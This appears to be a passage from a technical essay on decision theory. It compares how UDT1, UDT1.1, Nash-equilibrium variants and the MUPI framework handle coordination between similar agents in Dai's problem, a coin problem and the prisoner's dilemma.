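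None of this counts against UDT1.1 if, as *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* says, the theory was never meant to choose among equilibria. The post tries to identify which games belong to decision theory. It includes games in which every player has the same utility function, and suggests also including games in which some group of players can together guarantee each member the highest payoff that member can get in the game.

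In a stag hunt, hunting hares alone is safer, but both hunters get their maximum if they go after the stag together, so the game falls inside the boundary. Dai's harder game falls outside it, because each agent's maximum is 5 and no plan gives both agents 5. The prisoner's dilemma also falls outside, because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The poster thought that reducing game theory to decision theory would be like going back from Einstein to Newton, and that attempts would lead to a "zoo of solutions" with no single best one.

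The other participant was a little more hopeful, and proposed giving agents access to a *cooperative oracle*, an imaginary device that gives each agent the probabilities of the others' actions, chosen so that the resulting equilibria are close to Pareto-optimal. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal here if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. In Dai's harder game, both ways of differing are Pareto-optimal equilibria. The agents would coordinate because they consult the same oracle, but who gets 5 would still depend on the oracle. The poster had lost enthusiasm for a related device after realising that it would need "a will of its own" to get beyond mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which would make it another top-down solution, like Dai's.

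As the coin problem showed, UDT1.1 selects an equilibrium when the players rank the maps alike, but it gives no way to choose one when they rank them differently. Dai and the poster agree on this, but Dai took it as a reason to look for a fair merging rule, while the poster thought the subject ended there. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises the more basic question of how two UDT agents could predict or trust each other at all. Learning from repeated play often leads to correlated equilibria. In the harder game, a shared signal such as a traffic light would serve the agents well, giving them an average of 4.5 each, but in the prisoner's dilemma the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

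### Programs that are only similar

Two agents can also want the same thing and still run slightly different programs. In Dai's original problem, a difference in how they break ties can be enough to cost them the $10.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *k* that the other agent breaks ties the same way. Following its own map is then worth 10*k* dollars. If *k* is below one half, it does better to toss a coin, which is worth $5 whatever the other agent does. It could also switch to the other winning map, but if both agents switch, their maps still clash.

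A tiny difference in preferences has the same effect. Suppose agent 1 values AB at $10.01 and BA at $10, while agent 2 values AB at $10 and BA at $10.01. Agent 1 follows *f*₃ and agent 2 follows *f*₄, so each loses $10 because their preferences differ by a cent.

Suppose that one agent runs UDT1 and the other runs UDT1.1. The UDT1 agent thinks that the other agent's letter is equally likely to differ from its own whether it chooses A or B, so the two options tie and it returns A. The UDT1.1 agent assumes that both agents will follow the map it picks.

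| Agent that sees 1 | Agent that sees 2 | Letters | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT1 | UDT1 | A and A | $0 |
| UDT1.1 | UDT1.1 | A and B | $10 |
| UDT1 | UDT1.1 | A and B | $10 |
| UDT1.1 | UDT1 | A and A | $0 |

Whether the mixed pair wins depends on which agent gets which number, so the pair averages $5 if Omega assigns the numbers at random. The UDT1 agent can do better if it knows the other agent's program. The UDT1.1 agent's calculation doesn't depend on what the UDT1 agent does, so the UDT1 agent can work out which letter the UDT1.1 agent will return and return the other one. The pair then wins with either numbering.

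A mismatch is worse in the coin problem. Suppose the agent sees heads and runs UDT1.1, but the simulation of it on tails runs UDT1 with the pessimistic prior. The agent picks $20, the simulation picks $10, and the agent gets nothing, although running UDT1 on both faces would have earned $10. If the agent assigns probability *k* to the simulation running UDT1.1, it should pick $20 only if *k* exceeds one third, the same threshold the UDT1 agent faced. UDT1.1 avoids the problem only when it can assume that every run follows its map.

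*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* proposes a rule for players that aren't copies. In a game where everyone has the same utility function, each player should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and stick to it however its beliefs change during the game. The players only have to be rational enough and have no incentive to cheat. The post presents this as a version of UDT that people could use in real life, where they can't prove detailed theorems about each other's minds.

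The word "simplest" matters only when several plans tie for best. The coin problem has no tie, since $20 on both faces is the only best plan. In Dai's problem *f*₃ and *f*₄ tie, and which of them is simpler depends on the language in which each player describes them. Two players who both list letters alphabetically and numbers in order will probably agree, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

### Predicting copies instead of imagining other outputs

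FDT and UDT rely on *logical counterfactuals*, suppositions that a computation returns something it doesn't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes MUPI, a framework meant to produce cooperation between similar agents without such counterfactuals.

A MUPI agent spreads its belief over many possible *universes*. Each universe is a program that generates the agent's own actions as well as everything the agent perceives, so the agent is uncertain about which policy it is running. Write λ for a universe, *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action and *e* for what the agent perceives next. The agent predicts

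$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\; \lambda(e \mid h, a)$$

where *w* is its belief in each universe after taking its own action into account. It then chooses the action with the best predicted results. When it considers cooperating, it shifts belief towards universes in which it cooperates, and in many of those the agents that resemble it cooperate too. This is a form of evidential decision theory. The paper sets aside FDT and evidential choice between whole policies, because they are hard to formalise for an agent that acts in sequence.

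The paper's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one agent defects alone. The agent gives probability α to its opponent being an identical copy, and 1 − α to its opponent having a policy drawn independently from the same prior. Let *c* be the chance that an independent opponent cooperates. In the first round,

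$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 2\alpha + 2(1-\alpha)c$$

$$EU(\text{defect}) = \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1 + 2c)$$

The difference is 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks a copy is more likely than not. Otherwise it defects, and so does its opponent, which really is a copy. Each further round of identical play makes the copy hypothesis more probable. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy would defect *k* times in a row against a defector. After *k* such rounds, the agent switches to cooperation if

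$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1 + m_k}$$

An agent that starts with α = 0.2 therefore defects until $m_k$ drops below 0.25 and cooperates from then on. If $m_k$ never falls that far, the agent defects forever.

When agents are similar but not identical, the framework measures their similarity by how much more probable a particular pairing of agent and surroundings is under the prior than it would be if agent and surroundings were independent. The paper argues that an agent should expect such similarities because simpler universes should be considered more probable, and a universe containing two identical agents has a description about half as long as one containing two different agents of similar complexity.

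In the dilemma, the agents succeed because they always act alike. The paper assumes that they break ties in the same fixed way, so in a symmetric game with a shared history they return the same action in every round. By the same argument, they would fail in every round if they had no numbers and had to act differently.

MUPI allows agents to have different inputs. In its most general setting, each agent has a private history, which could include the number 1 or 2. But the paper doesn't work through a case like Dai's, and its guarantees in this setting are weak. It proves that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which those policies form a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent's policy is its best response according to its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. Two copies that return A on both numbers can therefore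 form such an equilibrium. Each need only believe that if it returned B, the other would too, and since neither ever returns B, neither finds out that this belief is wrong.

In Dai's problem, the prediction rule amounts to the calculation that evidential copies make, so the result again depends on their beliefs. If each copy is certain that both run the same map, and gives the four maps prior probabilities $w_1$ to $w_4$, the copies win with *f*₃ if

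$$\frac{w_3}{w_4} > \max\left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}, \frac{w_2}{w_1}\right)$$

They win with *f*₄ if $w_4/w_3$ exceeds the same quantity. With equal priors they tie and return the same letter.

A prior that favours simple universes might give the copies the bias they need, since the descriptions of *f*₃ and *f*₄ may differ in length. But it could just as easily favour one of the constant maps more strongly. An agent that compared whole maps wouldn't need the prior to be biased in the right way.

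MUPI agents share an oracle that helps them predict each other consistently. Its answers form a fixed point, so each agent's predictions already account for the others' predictions. One version of the framework also requires the agents to use the same prior. The paper lists the shared oracle as a limitation, because it makes the agents' predictions consistent in advance, and leaves coordination without one to future work.
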